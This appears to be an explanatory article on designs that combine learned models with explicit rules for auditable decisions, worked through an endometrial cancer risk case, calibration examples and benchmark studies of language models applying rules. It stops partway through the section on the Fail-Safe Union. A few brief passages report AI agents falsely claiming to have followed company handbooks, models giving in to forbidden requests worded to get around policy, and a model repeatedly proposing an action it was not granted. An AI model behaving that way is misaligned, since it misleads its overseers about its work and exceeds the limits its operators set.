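# Rule Wrappers and Rule-Governed Decision Structures for Auditable AI Decisions

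## Three ways to combine a learned model with explicit rules

Many decisions that organisations now hand to AI are already covered by written rules. A medical guideline sorts patients into treatment groups, a benefits law lists who qualifies, and a fee schedule fixes what a service costs. A learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples) contains no such rule that anyone could point to. Engineers who want its decisions to follow the rules can choose from three main designs. In an end-to-end model, the model makes the whole decision. In a post-hoc rule wrapper, the model makes a decision and rules then correct it. In a rule-governed structure, the model only reads the evidence, and a separate layer of rules controls the decision. The choice affects how often decisions break the rules and how much an auditor can find out afterwards.

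Medical software used rules long before it used learned models. The first attempts to turn guidelines into software, ONCOCIN and HELP, date from the start of the 1980s, and researchers developed several languages for writing guidelines from the late 1990s, including GLIF and PROforma, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*. The oldest standard for decision support is Arden Syntax, which moved from the standards body ASTM to the health-data body HL7 in 1997 or 1998. An Arden rule sits in a Medical Logic Module, a file with enough knowledge for one decision. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* lists the module's main slots as the data, the event that starts the module, the logic and the resulting action. Hospitals store the same value in different places, so the data slot needed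 local edits before a module would run at a new site. Arden programmers call this the "curly braces problem", after the brackets around the local references, and Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* shows them still working on it in 2022. Someone also had to enter the value in a structured field before a module could use it. Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, point out that Arden and GLIF execute rules reliably but cannot process a microscope slide or raw genetic data. Learned models can process such data, which makes the old rule engines interesting again.

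### A tumour that looks worse than it is

The EndoGov system assigns a risk group to patients with endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb. After surgery, doctors use the group to decide how much further treatment to recommend. The European Society of Gynaecological Oncology (ESGO) and two partner societies define four groups by the estimated risk that the cancer will return within five years. In the pocket edition of their guideline, ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), low risk means below 8%, intermediate 8–14%, high-intermediate 15–24%, and high 25% or more. The guideline recommends no further treatment for low-risk patients, and radiotherapy and chemotherapy for high-risk patients.

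Pathologists grade a tumour by how abnormal it looks under the microscope, and a high grade normally means a worse prognosis. Some molecular findings outrank grade, including a mutation in POLE, a gene for an enzyme that copies DNA. *Current Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers for Endometrial Cancer in Clinical Practice* recounts that in 2013 The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American tumour-profiling project, reported no recurrences among POLE-mutated endometrial cancers of any grade, which made up 7% of those it studied. Guideline writers turned this finding into a rule. The mutation also outranks other molecular findings. In *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma*, Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues (2025) tell pathologists to classify a tumour with the mutation as POLE-mutated even if it also has an abnormal p53 protein, which alone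 usually points to high risk.

Patient TCGA-AP-A051 has both kinds of evidence, and they conflict. The tumour looks high-grade and serous, an aggressive type, but it carries a POLE mutation. Dai and colleagues gave the case to a conventional fusion model, a neural network that blends several kinds of patient data into one prediction. It predicted high risk, while EndoGov returned low risk. The patient would receive radiotherapy with chemotherapy if classed as high risk, and no further treatment if classed as low risk.

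Dai and colleagues do not give this tumour's stage, meaning how far it had spread. EndoGov's POLE rule assigns low risk to any confirmed mutation regardless of stage, but the guidelines are narrower. According to *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer*, the 2021 edition put POLE-mutated tumours in the low-risk group only up to stage II, and *Endometrial Cancer* adds that it made no recommendation for advanced ones. The 2025 edition labels stages III and IVA "uncertain". EndoGov's rule therefore requires a low-risk classification for this patient, but the guideline requires it only if the tumour was at stage I or II.

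### The designs as formulas

The input x is everything the system receives about the patient: slide images, molecular data and the clinical record. The decision D(x) is, in this example, one of the four risk groups. Dai and colleagues describe each design by what comes between x and D(x).

For an end-to-end model the formula is

D(x) = f(x)

where f is the trained model. All the evidence on TCGA-AP-A051 goes in together and one label comes out, in this case "high". The rule acts nowhere. The fusion model did receive molecular data, though as a long string of numbers and without a field that reads "POLE: mutated", and nothing in the formula gives that signal priority over the look of the cells. How much it counts depends on what happened in training. A language model with the guideline pasted into its prompt belongs under this formula too, since the guideline is then one more part of x. Handschuh,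 Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, begin from the same fork: designers either write the rules into the prompt or keep them executable.

For a post-hoc rule wrapper it is

D(x) = R(f(x))

where R is a procedure that takes the model's finished answer and may replace it. The model f again returns "high" for the patient. R establishes that the POLE rule applies and changes the label to "low". (Dai and colleagues trace this patient only through the fusion model and EndoGov, so the wrapper's path here is worked out from the formula.) Read literally, the formula lacks an ingredient. R receives nothing except f(x), and the word "high" carries no trace of a POLE mutation. A working wrapper has to get the POLE status from somewhere, either because f outputs it next to the label or because R can also read the patient's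 record.

Dai and colleagues object that a wrapper applies its rules only after the model has produced its output, too late to guide how evidence is gathered or confidence is calibrated. The point about evidence follows from the formula, but the one about confidence seems weaker, because an engineer could have R recompute the confidence along with the label.

For a rule-governed structure it is

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

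where P stands for the models that extract evidence and P(x) for the facts they report. R has changed its meaning: it is now the rule set itself, a list of conditions with their outcomes. G is the procedure that applies those rules to those facts. For TCGA-AP-A051, P(x) would include entries such as "histology: serous" and "molecular subtype: POLE-mutated". At least two of EndoGov's twelve rules match them. One sends serous tumours to high risk and the other sends POLE-mutated tumours to low risk, and because the POLE rule has the higher priority, G returns "low". The formula has no step at which a model's overall verdict needs correcting.

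The wrapper and the structure give this patient the same label, so this case alone does not justify building the more elaborate system. The two designs differ when no mandatory rule applies, as happened for 262 of the 541 patients in EndoGov's main test. A wrapper then passes the model's answer through unchanged, including any weaknesses, while a rule-governed structure still puts the extracted facts through G. Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue includes a pattern similar to each design. In "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model offers an answer that rules accept, reject or narrow. In "Model as Sensor", the model turns text into proposed facts, and a rule determines whether each one counts.

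### Terms for the parts of a decision

An *evidence field* is a named, typed fact that rules can read, such as "POLE status: mutated". If a laboratory letter mentions a variant in the POLE gene, a person or a model must turn that sentence into an evidence field before a rule can use it. A *trigger* is the evidence that makes a mandatory rule apply, which for this patient is the POLE mutation. If the tumour has the mutation but the field is empty, for instance because nobody ordered the test, the rule will not fire in either a wrapper or a rule-governed structure.

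An *override* occurs when a rule replaces the conclusion that a model or the other evidence would give. In the wrapper, the POLE rule overrides a finished label, while in EndoGov it overrides the conclusion that the serous appearance would lead to.

A *decision record* is the stored evidence, rule versions, matched rules and steps behind one decision. EndoGov stores the matched rule and the guideline clause it came from, the source of the molecular finding (a direct DNA result or an estimate from RNA), the result of a final consistency check, the reasoning chain and the confidence score. The record needs rule versions because guidelines change. A stage III tumour with a POLE mutation had no risk group under the 2021 edition and is labelled "uncertain" under the 2025 edition, so an auditor must know which edition was in force to tell whether a decision complied.

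### Calibration, with ten patients

Most models attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each decision. *Calibration* is how closely these scores match the share of decisions that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred decisions with a score of 0.9 are correct.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the cases into groups with similar confidence. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct decisions, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

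ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

The sum runs over the groups. N is the total number of cases, n is the number in the group, a is the share of the group's decisions that were right, and c is the group's average confidence. A lower value is better.

In an example with ten patients, the system assigns eight of them a risk group with confidence 0.9 and gets six right. Its accuracy is 0.75, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It assigns the other two with confidence 0.5 and gets one right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the high-confidence assignments.

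Now suppose the system makes the same ten decisions, seven of them right, but assigns each a confidence of 0.7. The ECE falls to zero, yet patients are no better off, and a doctor with time to double-check three cases has lost the only hint about which ones to choose. A low ECE therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate system or useful confidence scores. The example is slightly simplified because it uses only the confidence in the chosen group. Dai and colleagues report a version of ECE that covers the probabilities for all four risk groups, and they warn against comparing it with figures for a plain high-risk-or-not prediction.

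If f returns "high" with confidence 0.9 and the wrapper overrides that label with "low", the 0.9 still describes "high". Leaving it next to the new label would be a mistake, and the wrapper formula doesn't specify what should replace it.

### Following the rule, being right, being checkable

Applying a guideline, making correct decisions, and making decisions that people can inspect are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others.

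A decision follows a rule if it matches what the rule requires given the evidence the system has. Suppose a laboratory swaps two samples, and the field for a patient with an aggressive tumour wrongly reads "POLE: mutated". A wrapper and a rule-governed structure would both apply the POLE rule correctly, and the patient would go without treatment she needs. The decision record would show no sign of the error, and an auditor could use it to trace the error to the POLE result only if somebody had a reason to repeat the test.

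Compliance also covers only the cases that have a rule. When Dai and colleagues applied rules to the answers of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, the combination never contradicted a mandatory rule whose trigger the system had detected, but it put only 52.9% of all patients in the correct risk group. An end-to-end model can also comply with a rule for an unrelated reason. It might label TCGA-AP-A051 "low" because of an incidental feature of the slide unrelated to POLE. That label would comply with the rule, and at stage I or II it would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the model will label the next POLE-mutated patient.

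A single patient's outcome can't show whether the system classified her correctly. A low-risk patient can have a recurrence without having been misclassified, because the low-risk group allows for a risk of up to 8%. Researchers therefore compare the system's label with a reference label. If they derived the reference label from the guideline, as with the 95 patients in EndoGov's external test, then measuring whether the system is right is nearly the same as measuring whether it follows the guideline.

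When engineers have translated a guideline into code, "following the rule" can mean following either the code or the guideline. For a stage III tumour with a confirmed POLE mutation, EndoGov's rule returns "low", whereas the 2025 guideline has "uncertain" and calls for a case-by-case discussion among specialists. The system would have followed its own rule but departed from the current guideline. Because the record shows the rule beside its source clause, a reader could see where the two diverged.

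## How end-to-end models lose or misapply rules

Choosing the most accurate end-to-end model can favor one that ignores a mandatory rule. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients, and the rule changes the answer for 20 of them. A model that always ignores the rule but gets everyone else right is 98% accurate. Another that follows the rule for all 20 but makes 25 mistakes among the other 980 is 97.5% accurate.

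Training has a similar bias. It adjusts the model to lower the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are across all patients:

average loss = 0.98 × (loss on ordinary cases) + 0.02 × (loss on rule cases)

A small improvement on the ordinary cases counts 49 times as much as an equal improvement on the rule cases. The ordinary cases also strengthen the association that the rule is meant to break, because a high-grade appearance usually does mean higher risk in endometrial cancers without a POLE mutation. Dai and colleagues call it a *logic blind spot* when a model performs well on average but violates a high-priority rule in a small group of patients whose correct decision the guideline already settles. They argue that a slide gives a fusion model so much evidence about appearance that it outweighs a single mutation. The conventional fusion models they tested broke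 guideline rules.

The averages alone don't make a blind spot inevitable, though. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is very high for confident mistakes. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on ordinary cases and 0.01 on rule cases, each ordinary case adds 0.01 to the total loss and each rule case adds 4.6. The 20 rule cases then make up about nine-tenths of the total, so training will reduce their loss. But it can do so by memorising features of the 20 patients' slides, and the model may never learn that the mutation is what matters. It would then fail on new rule cases despite getting the training cases right.

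### Putting the rule into the training

One remedy is to multiply the loss on each rare rule case by 49, which gives the two groups equal weight. This requires someone to mark which training patients have the trigger, and it adds no new patients. If most of the 20 came from one hospital, the model may learn to recognise that hospital's slides. Reweighting also distorts the confidence scores, because the model trains as if half of all patients needed the override.

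Engineers can also write the rule into the loss. A method called semantic loss adds a penalty when the model gives probability to answers that the rule forbids:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (−log p(allowed))

Here p(allowed) is the total probability the model gives to the answers the rule permits, and λ is the weight the engineer gives the rule. For a patient with a POLE mutation, EndoGov's rule permits only "low". If the model gives "low" a probability of 0.05, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 3.0. If it gives "low" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. For a patient without the mutation, this rule permits every answer, so the penalty is zero. Calculating the penalty doesn't require a reference label, so engineers can also use patients whose POLE status they know but whose risk group nobody has recorded.

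Logic Tensor Networks apply the same idea to whole sets of logical statements. Each statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training raises those degrees. In DeepProbLog, neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts, and a logic program uses them to calculate the probability of a conclusion. Training then uses errors in the conclusion to correct the networks.

A low penalty at the end of training means that the model mostly followed the rule on the training patients. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule for the next patient, because the finished model is still f(x), with no step that checks the rule. Dai and colleagues add that these methods need rules in a form that training can adjust to gradually, and enough training cases in the group that the rule covers. Such cases are scarce for patients with rare but decisive mutations. Their objection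 applies less to DeepProbLog, whose logic program still runs when the trained system decides. Its conclusion follows from the rules and the facts that the networks output, which makes DeepProbLog close to a rule-governed structure, although the networks can still get those facts wrong.

A more practical objection to the penalty is that computing it requires POLE status as an evidence field for the training patients. If that field is also available during use, running the rule is simpler than training a network to imitate it, and the rule applies every time. Training-time constraints make more sense where the field will be missing later, for instance in a clinic that has slides but no DNA test. Even there, changing the guideline means retraining the network.

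### Exceptions to exceptions

A language model can misapply a guideline even when the text is in its prompt, especially where exceptions have their own exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested eight models on such chains of exceptions and compared them with a rule engine made by their own company, Aethis.

The researchers used 225 scenarios in four domains: two requirements of British naturalisation law, an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy modelled on London wordings for construction projects. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts about the applicant or claim, and had to answer whether the facts satisfied the rules. The prompt was generic and gave no hints about exemptions. The researchers ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer. They did not test every model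 on every part.

The spacecraft statute requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if this expression is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies, because D is true even though A and B are false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in two. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, was right every time.

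Only GPT-5-nano had much trouble with the naturalisation scenarios, which have alternative routes but no deep chains. Every model tested on the 56 scenarios about the "life in the UK" requirement got all of them right. On the 43 scenarios about English language skills, the stronger models made no errors, GPT-5-mini made one, and the very cheap GPT-5-nano made 22. The table gives the errors Simpson and colleagues found in the two harder domains in March 2026 and again in April, when they had added 16 insurance scenarios. A dash means they did not run the test.

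| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | – | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0 of 68 | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10.3%) | 1 of 68 (1.5%) | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | – | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25.0%) | – | – | – |
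| GPT-5-nano | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 12 of 58 (20.7%) | 9 of 74 (12.2%) |
| GPT-5.3 | – | – | 4 of 11 (36.4%), chain cases only | – |

In every error in the March baseline, the models turned down a person or claim that qualified. Simpson and colleagues describe two mistakes behind these errors. In *exemption anchoring*, the model identifies that the applicant fails the main route and then discounts the exemptions, although any one of them would be enough. In *exception chain collapse*, it fails to track which exception cancels which. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of its seven failed spacecraft scenarios, it was wrong in all 70 runs, so a majority vote would not have helped.

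The researchers also tried to fix the prompt. The new version told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly accepted 20, including some with 499 flight hours. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. This was a single attempt, and as of July the researchers had not yet tested the three other prompt designs they had planned.

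In April, Opus 4.6 made one spacecraft error, down from seven in an earlier run with the same model name and prompt. Simpson and colleagues conclude that providers change models without notice. If they are right, passing a test in March does not show that the model running in April would pass it. Their own software could also explain the change. It had previously cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted the blanks as errors, which made the model look far worse than it was. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort that they could not reproduce, and they suspect the software was at fault there too.

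Because the best models already did well on the original insurance test, the researchers wrote 20 harder scenarios. GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20 right, GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 got 19 each, and Opus 4.7 got 18. The other three configurations all made the same error in the claimant's favour, approving a claim that the policy excludes. The project was large enough for a late exception in the chain, but that exception depended on an earlier condition that the claim had failed.

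The rule engine scored 100% throughout, but the researchers gave it clean facts and judged answers by the rules they had written for it. They also wrote 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, and no construction-insurance specialist checked the insurance answers. The error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary applications. The study does show that capable models made repeatable mistakes on short rule texts in early 2026, and that the strongest of them had mostly stopped making those particular mistakes within weeks.

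### Newer models and longer rulebooks

All of those models are now old. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 models, most of them newer. They included OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and xAI's Grok-4.7, but no Claude model. The models worked as agents on 240 tasks in six domains, including tax, procurement and database administration. Each agent had to find the relevant rules in real rule documents, collect the facts from several files and work out the answer. A wrong answer scored zero, and a judge model scored the reasoning behind a right answer out of 100. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average score, 55.3, so its accuracy was at least 55.3%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, had the lowest, 27.0.

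Average scores fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more, and they also fell as chains of dependent rules grew longer. The number of rules can't fully explain the scores, though. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax tasks, which involved about 12 rules on average, but only 27 on procurement tasks, which involved about nine. Perhaps tax rules appeared more often in its training data.

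Yuan and colleagues also gave the agents a verified list of the rules and how they depend on each other. GPT-6.1-Sol's score rose only to 60.4, so applying rules the model already has is much of the difficulty. In a game scenario, one rule said that a protective ward disappears the first time it is triggered. Qwen3.8-Flash, a model from Alibaba, retrieved the rule but kept treating the ward as active, and carried the mistake into every later step.

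However, low benchmark scores may reflect errors in the tests themselves. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine older tests of policy-based decisions in November and found errors in the answer keys and scoring programs. One program for tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After they fixed it, three small current models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the same answers. Other errors raised scores, as in a test that gave full marks to replies that left out a required decision.

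Xiao and Cai also gave the three models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked how much property would stay unprotected from creditors under federal exemptions. Without worked steps, all three answered every case correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5 got only 50 right when it was given the original benchmark's intermediate amounts, some of which were too low. A cheap model can now apply a bounded set of rules perfectly in a test like this, but a wrong fact in its input can still lead it to wrong answers. Xiao and Cai did not audit *RuleTrek*, but its makers had two people check every task, and 56 of the 240 failed the first review and needed revision.

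Many rules also govern how a decision is reached. *CXBench* (October 2026) ran seven models through customer-service tasks in regulated industries and graded outcome and process separately. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right outcome, but under 6% also followed the required process. In government benefits, the figures were 84% and 4%. One insurance rule required the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting had authority to do so, and agents broke it in 47 runs that reached the right outcome. The size of the gap depends partly on the grading method. Of the 466 runs with a right outcome and a faulty process, fixed checks caught 137, and only a judge model flagged the other 329. Even if only the 137 are counted, an organisation that checks outcomes alone will miss broken rules.

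Other benchmarks from earlier in 2026 have out-of-date scores but help show how models fail. *HANDBOOK.md* (July 2026) tested agents under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best configuration passed 36.2% of trials. Typical failures included letting a recent request override the handbook, skipping a required check, and falsely claiming to have complied. *COMPASS* (2026) tested seven models under company policies. They handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of forbidden requests worded to get around the policy.

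### Prose Policy

Handschuh and colleagues call a policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt a *Prose Policy*, and list it among five failures to look for in a design review. They object that nobody can test such a policy, review a change to it against cases, or tell from an answer which sentence the model followed.

A policy in a prompt can be tested as a whole. Simpson and colleagues did this by running 68 scenarios through one and counting the errors. But nobody can test one rule in a prompt on its own and rely on the result, because any sentence can affect how the model applies any other. For example, the instruction added to repair the spacecraft prompt was accurate, and a careful reader of the new prompt would have approved it, but it produced 20 wrong acceptances that only a rerun of the whole test revealed. By contrast, an engineer can run an executable POLE rule on a handful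 of cases and know that it will behave the same way for every patient with the same evidence fields.

Asking the model to cite the sentence it followed does not solve the problem, because it can cite the correct sentence and still make the wrong decision. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested models on 2,290 legal and policy provisions and found that they often retrieved the relevant passages but failed to work out which clause overrides which. They also tended to apply a general rule and silently drop the exceptions nested inside it, and they got sharply worse as the nesting deepened.

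Splitting up the policy helps some models. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models that check content against a written policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built for such checks, scored 23.6% with the whole policy in the prompt and 52.4% with one rule at a time. Asking about each rule separately also allows each question to be tested separately. But the system must then combine the answers and decide which rule takes precedence, and if it uses another prompt to do this, the difficulty moves to that prompt. Handschuh and colleagues recommend turning the policy into executable rules and putting into the prompt only what the current step needs.

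### When a model alone is enough

When the rules are few, a good model will usually apply them correctly from the prompt, and many decisions need nothing more. In Handschuh and colleagues' simulated intake conversations, a reasoning model did about as well as their hybrid up to 48 questions but worse at 64. On an easy review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs, cost well under half as much as the hybrid, and took a third of the time.

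The available evidence suggests that current models also handle short exception chains reliably. Simpson and colleagues compared models with their own pipeline, in which a model extracts the facts and the engine applies the rule, on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. The pipeline did best where a rule combines several conditions. Hearsay, for example, requires a statement that was made out of court and is offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. Sonnet 4.6 alone got 35 of 47 hearsay cases right, and the pipeline got 45. On six tasks that the researchers drew at random, mostly judgements about a single clause, the pipeline had no statistically significant advantage over either Claude model.

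The hearsay task also shows how quickly newer models can narrow such gaps. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, tested OpenAI's o1 on the same LegalBench task. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.71 when it answered from a few examples and 0.93 when it only extracted the facts and a solver applied the rule. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 answered 40 of the 47 cases correctly without a solver, and the gap between it and the pipeline was no longer statistically significant. A team that built a rule layer solely to improve accuracy on a three-part test might no longer need it a year later.

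Some decisions cannot be written as rules. A pathologist can recognise a serous tumour, and a reader can judge whether a letter sounds threatening, without being able to list conditions that a program could check. A learned model is the reasonable choice for such decisions, because the alternative is a bad rule. The case for using a model alone is much weaker when the organisation must prove which rule determined a decision, or when some actions must never happen. Handschuh and colleagues treat either requirement as sufficient reason for a hybrid, however well the model scores.

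## How a post-hoc wrapper overrides a model

An organisation that already runs a model can add a mandatory rule without retraining it. A post-hoc rule wrapper sits between the model and whoever acts on its answer, and its algorithm is short:

1. Receive the model's proposed decision.
2. Test the conditions of the rules.
3. If no condition holds, pass the proposal through unchanged.
4. If a condition holds, replace the proposal, tighten it or refuse it.

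A wrapper can replace the model's proposal with the rule's own outcome, as when the POLE rule turns "high" into "low". It can tighten the proposal by moving it to a stricter level on a fixed scale, for instance from releasing a payment to holding it. It can also refuse the proposal, issuing no decision and giving a reason, after which the model tries again or a person takes over. Replacement suits a rule that leaves exactly one permitted answer. Refusal makes more sense for a rule such as a ban on refunds above 500 euros, which doesn't determine what should happen to a request for 600.

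Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate refusal with a model that has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. The model may look up the requirements and answer the applicant, but it may not send an admission offer. If it proposes the offer anyway, a rule blocks it and gives the reason "action not granted for this task", which is included in the next prompt. The task stops after four steps, so a model that keeps proposing the offer can use up all four calls without sending it.

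### Wrappers with and without evidence

A wrapper that receives only the model's label can't enforce the POLE rule. If the model labels two patients "high" and only one has the POLE mutation, the wrapper must give both the same output, so it either breaks the rule for the patient with the mutation or risks misclassifying the other.

Such a wrapper can still enforce rules about the output itself. It can reject a label outside the four risk groups, cap a drug dose or block a reply that contains an account number. For any other rule, the wrapper also needs evidence fields:

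D(x) = R(f(x), E(x))

Here E(x) stands for the evidence fields, which may come from a laboratory database, a form or a second model.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) applies eight fixed rules to synthetic banking cases, such as suspicious transactions. The rules read fields such as the risk score, the amount and the completeness of the file. Seven rules act before the system calls the language model. For example, if the file is less than 15% complete, the system defers the case at once. The eighth rule acts after the call. If the file is less than 30% complete, it replaces the model's proposal with a deferral, or with an escalation if the risk score is above 0.7.

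As described, the eighth rule's outcome depends only on the fields, so running it before the model would avoid a model call without changing any decision. But the bank could then no longer compare the model's proposal with the rule's outcome and count how often the model would have gone wrong on its own.

### Why the two designs often give the same label

The same reasoning applies to a wrapper and a rule-governed structure. Give both the same evidence fields E and the same mandatory rules, and let m(E) be the outcome that those rules require. The wrapper then computes

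D(x) = m(E) if a mandatory rule applies, and f(x) otherwise

while the rule-governed structure computes

D(x) = m(E) if a mandatory rule applies, and g(E) otherwise

where g is whatever procedure the structure uses for the remaining cases. The two designs agree on every case that a mandatory rule covers. The quality of f makes no difference on these cases. In EndoGov's main test, mandatory rules settled 279 of the 541 patients. A wrapper with EndoGov's fields and rules would have given those 279 patients the same labels even if its model had guessed at random.

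Any difference in accuracy must then come from the other 262 patients, 48% of the total. If g is right ten percentage points more often than f on those patients, the structure gains about five points overall. It could also be less accurate, because f receives the whole input, including details of the slide that no evidence field captures, whereas g receives only the fields. The formulas don't determine which is better. The wrapper that Dai and colleagues tested used GPT-4o for these patients, so its low overall accuracy is weak evidence of how a wrapper around a stronger model would perform.

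The argument depends on both designs having the same fields, and supplying those fields can make a wrapper more work than it seems. If the hospital's laboratory system already stores POLE status, adding the rule is a small job. If the status appears only in scanned letters, somebody has to build and test a component that extracts it, and the hospital has then built much of a rule-governed structure.

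Both designs also need the same priorities among rules. Without priorities, a wrapper that ran its rules one after another would return the last rule's outcome, so patient TCGA-AP-A051 would be rated "high" if the serous rule followed the POLE rule.

### Testing the objections to wrappers

Dai and colleagues argue that a wrapper changes only the final label. They say it does not show whether the system detected the trigger correctly, which guideline clauses applied, how the system resolved conflicts, or whether anything checked the final output against the rules.

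This is a fair description of a wrapper that stores only its final label. But a wrapper with evidence fields already has the matched rules and their priorities when it overrides the model, so an engineer can have it store them along with the source of each field. Links from rules to guideline clauses work equally well in both designs. EndoGov's own records can't reveal missed triggers. If the molecular component misses a mutation, the record shows a patient without one. Dai and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the system with reference labels.

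Their objection that a wrapper acts too late to guide evidence gathering is stronger. Rules that run before the decision can determine which evidence to gather. They could check for POLE status first, trigger a DNA test if it is missing, and skip a costly analysis that can't change the outcome. A wrapper can reject a decision because a field is empty and send the case back, but only after the model has run.

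However, EndoGov makes little use of this advantage. Its three specialist components report on the slide, the molecular data and the clinical record before any rule runs. The molecular component uses a direct DNA result if there is one and RNA otherwise, and this order is built into the component. The matched rules determine which guideline passages the system retrieves, but in the published algorithm no rule makes a component gather more evidence about the patient.

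EndoGov also ends with a step that looks very much like a wrapper. Its validator receives a proposed label, recalculates the risk group that the guideline rules require from the evidence fields, and accepts, rejects or corrects the label. Dai and colleagues themselves call it a "post-hoc validator". In the main test it recorded 261 interventions:

| Reason for the intervention | Patients |
|---|---|
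| Abnormal p53 | 166 |
| Advanced stage | 54 |
| POLE mutation | 28 |
| High-risk tumour type | 5 |
| Inconsistent stage, no mandatory rule | 8 |

Dai and colleagues explain that most of these interventions applied a rule rather than correcting a mistake by the language model. Yet they describe the 28 POLE interventions as label rewrites. According to their algorithm, the rules should have set those labels to "low" before the validator ran, and they don't explain what was left to rewrite. At least for these patients, governing a decision and correcting it afterwards are less distinct than the formulas suggest.

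The validator has the same strengths and limits as any wrapper with evidence fields. Dai and colleagues tested it on 26 deliberately difficult cases, including labels that contradicted a rule, missing fields and stages at the edge of a rule's range, and it intercepted all of them. However, it cannot correct for a trigger that an earlier component missed.

### When overrides make decisions worse

An override can replace good decisions with bad ones when its rule's condition is loosely defined, unlike in the cases so far, where the rule's outcome was correct whenever its condition held. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured this on 600 synthetic tasks about company and public policies. A small language model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, chose between "not allowed", "conditional" and "needs review". The researchers then added a controller, a fixed program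 that read the retrieved policy statements and the task's context and could override the model.

The controller changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It turned 181 wrong decisions into right ones and 137 right decisions into wrong ones, and it replaced 83 wrong decisions with other wrong ones. The net gain was 44 decisions, or 7.3 percentage points. The average conceals large differences between the four kinds of task:

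| Task | Accuracy without controller | Accuracy with controller |
|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |

The controller scored perfectly on the 150 conflict tasks, but the correct answer to all of them was "needs review", so sending every conflict to a person would earn full marks. On the other 450 tasks, the controller corrected 92 wrong decisions and made 137 correct ones wrong, even though the researchers had studied errors on the same tasks while developing it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend overrides only where a rule has a precise meaning, such as an explicit prohibition, a missing mandatory document or a required escalation.

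Results were much better for the banking rules, which have exact numerical conditions. With the policy only in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, was right in 42.2% of 300 cases. With the eight rules and three other controls, the system was right in 90.9%. The rules decided only 32.7% of the cases, so they can account for at most 33 of the 49 percentage points gained. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González also used rule-based scoring to produce the reference answers, which favours a system that decides by similar rules.

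### The Fail-Safe Union

One way to limit the damage from a bad override is to allow changes in only one direction. Handschuh and colleagues call this design a *Fail-Safe Union*. Designers first rank the possible outcomes from least to most strict. For a payment desk, the ranks might be release (0), hold (1) and block (2). The rules and the model each give a verdict, and the strictest verdict wins:

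rank of outcome = max(rank of rules' verdict, rank of model's verdict)

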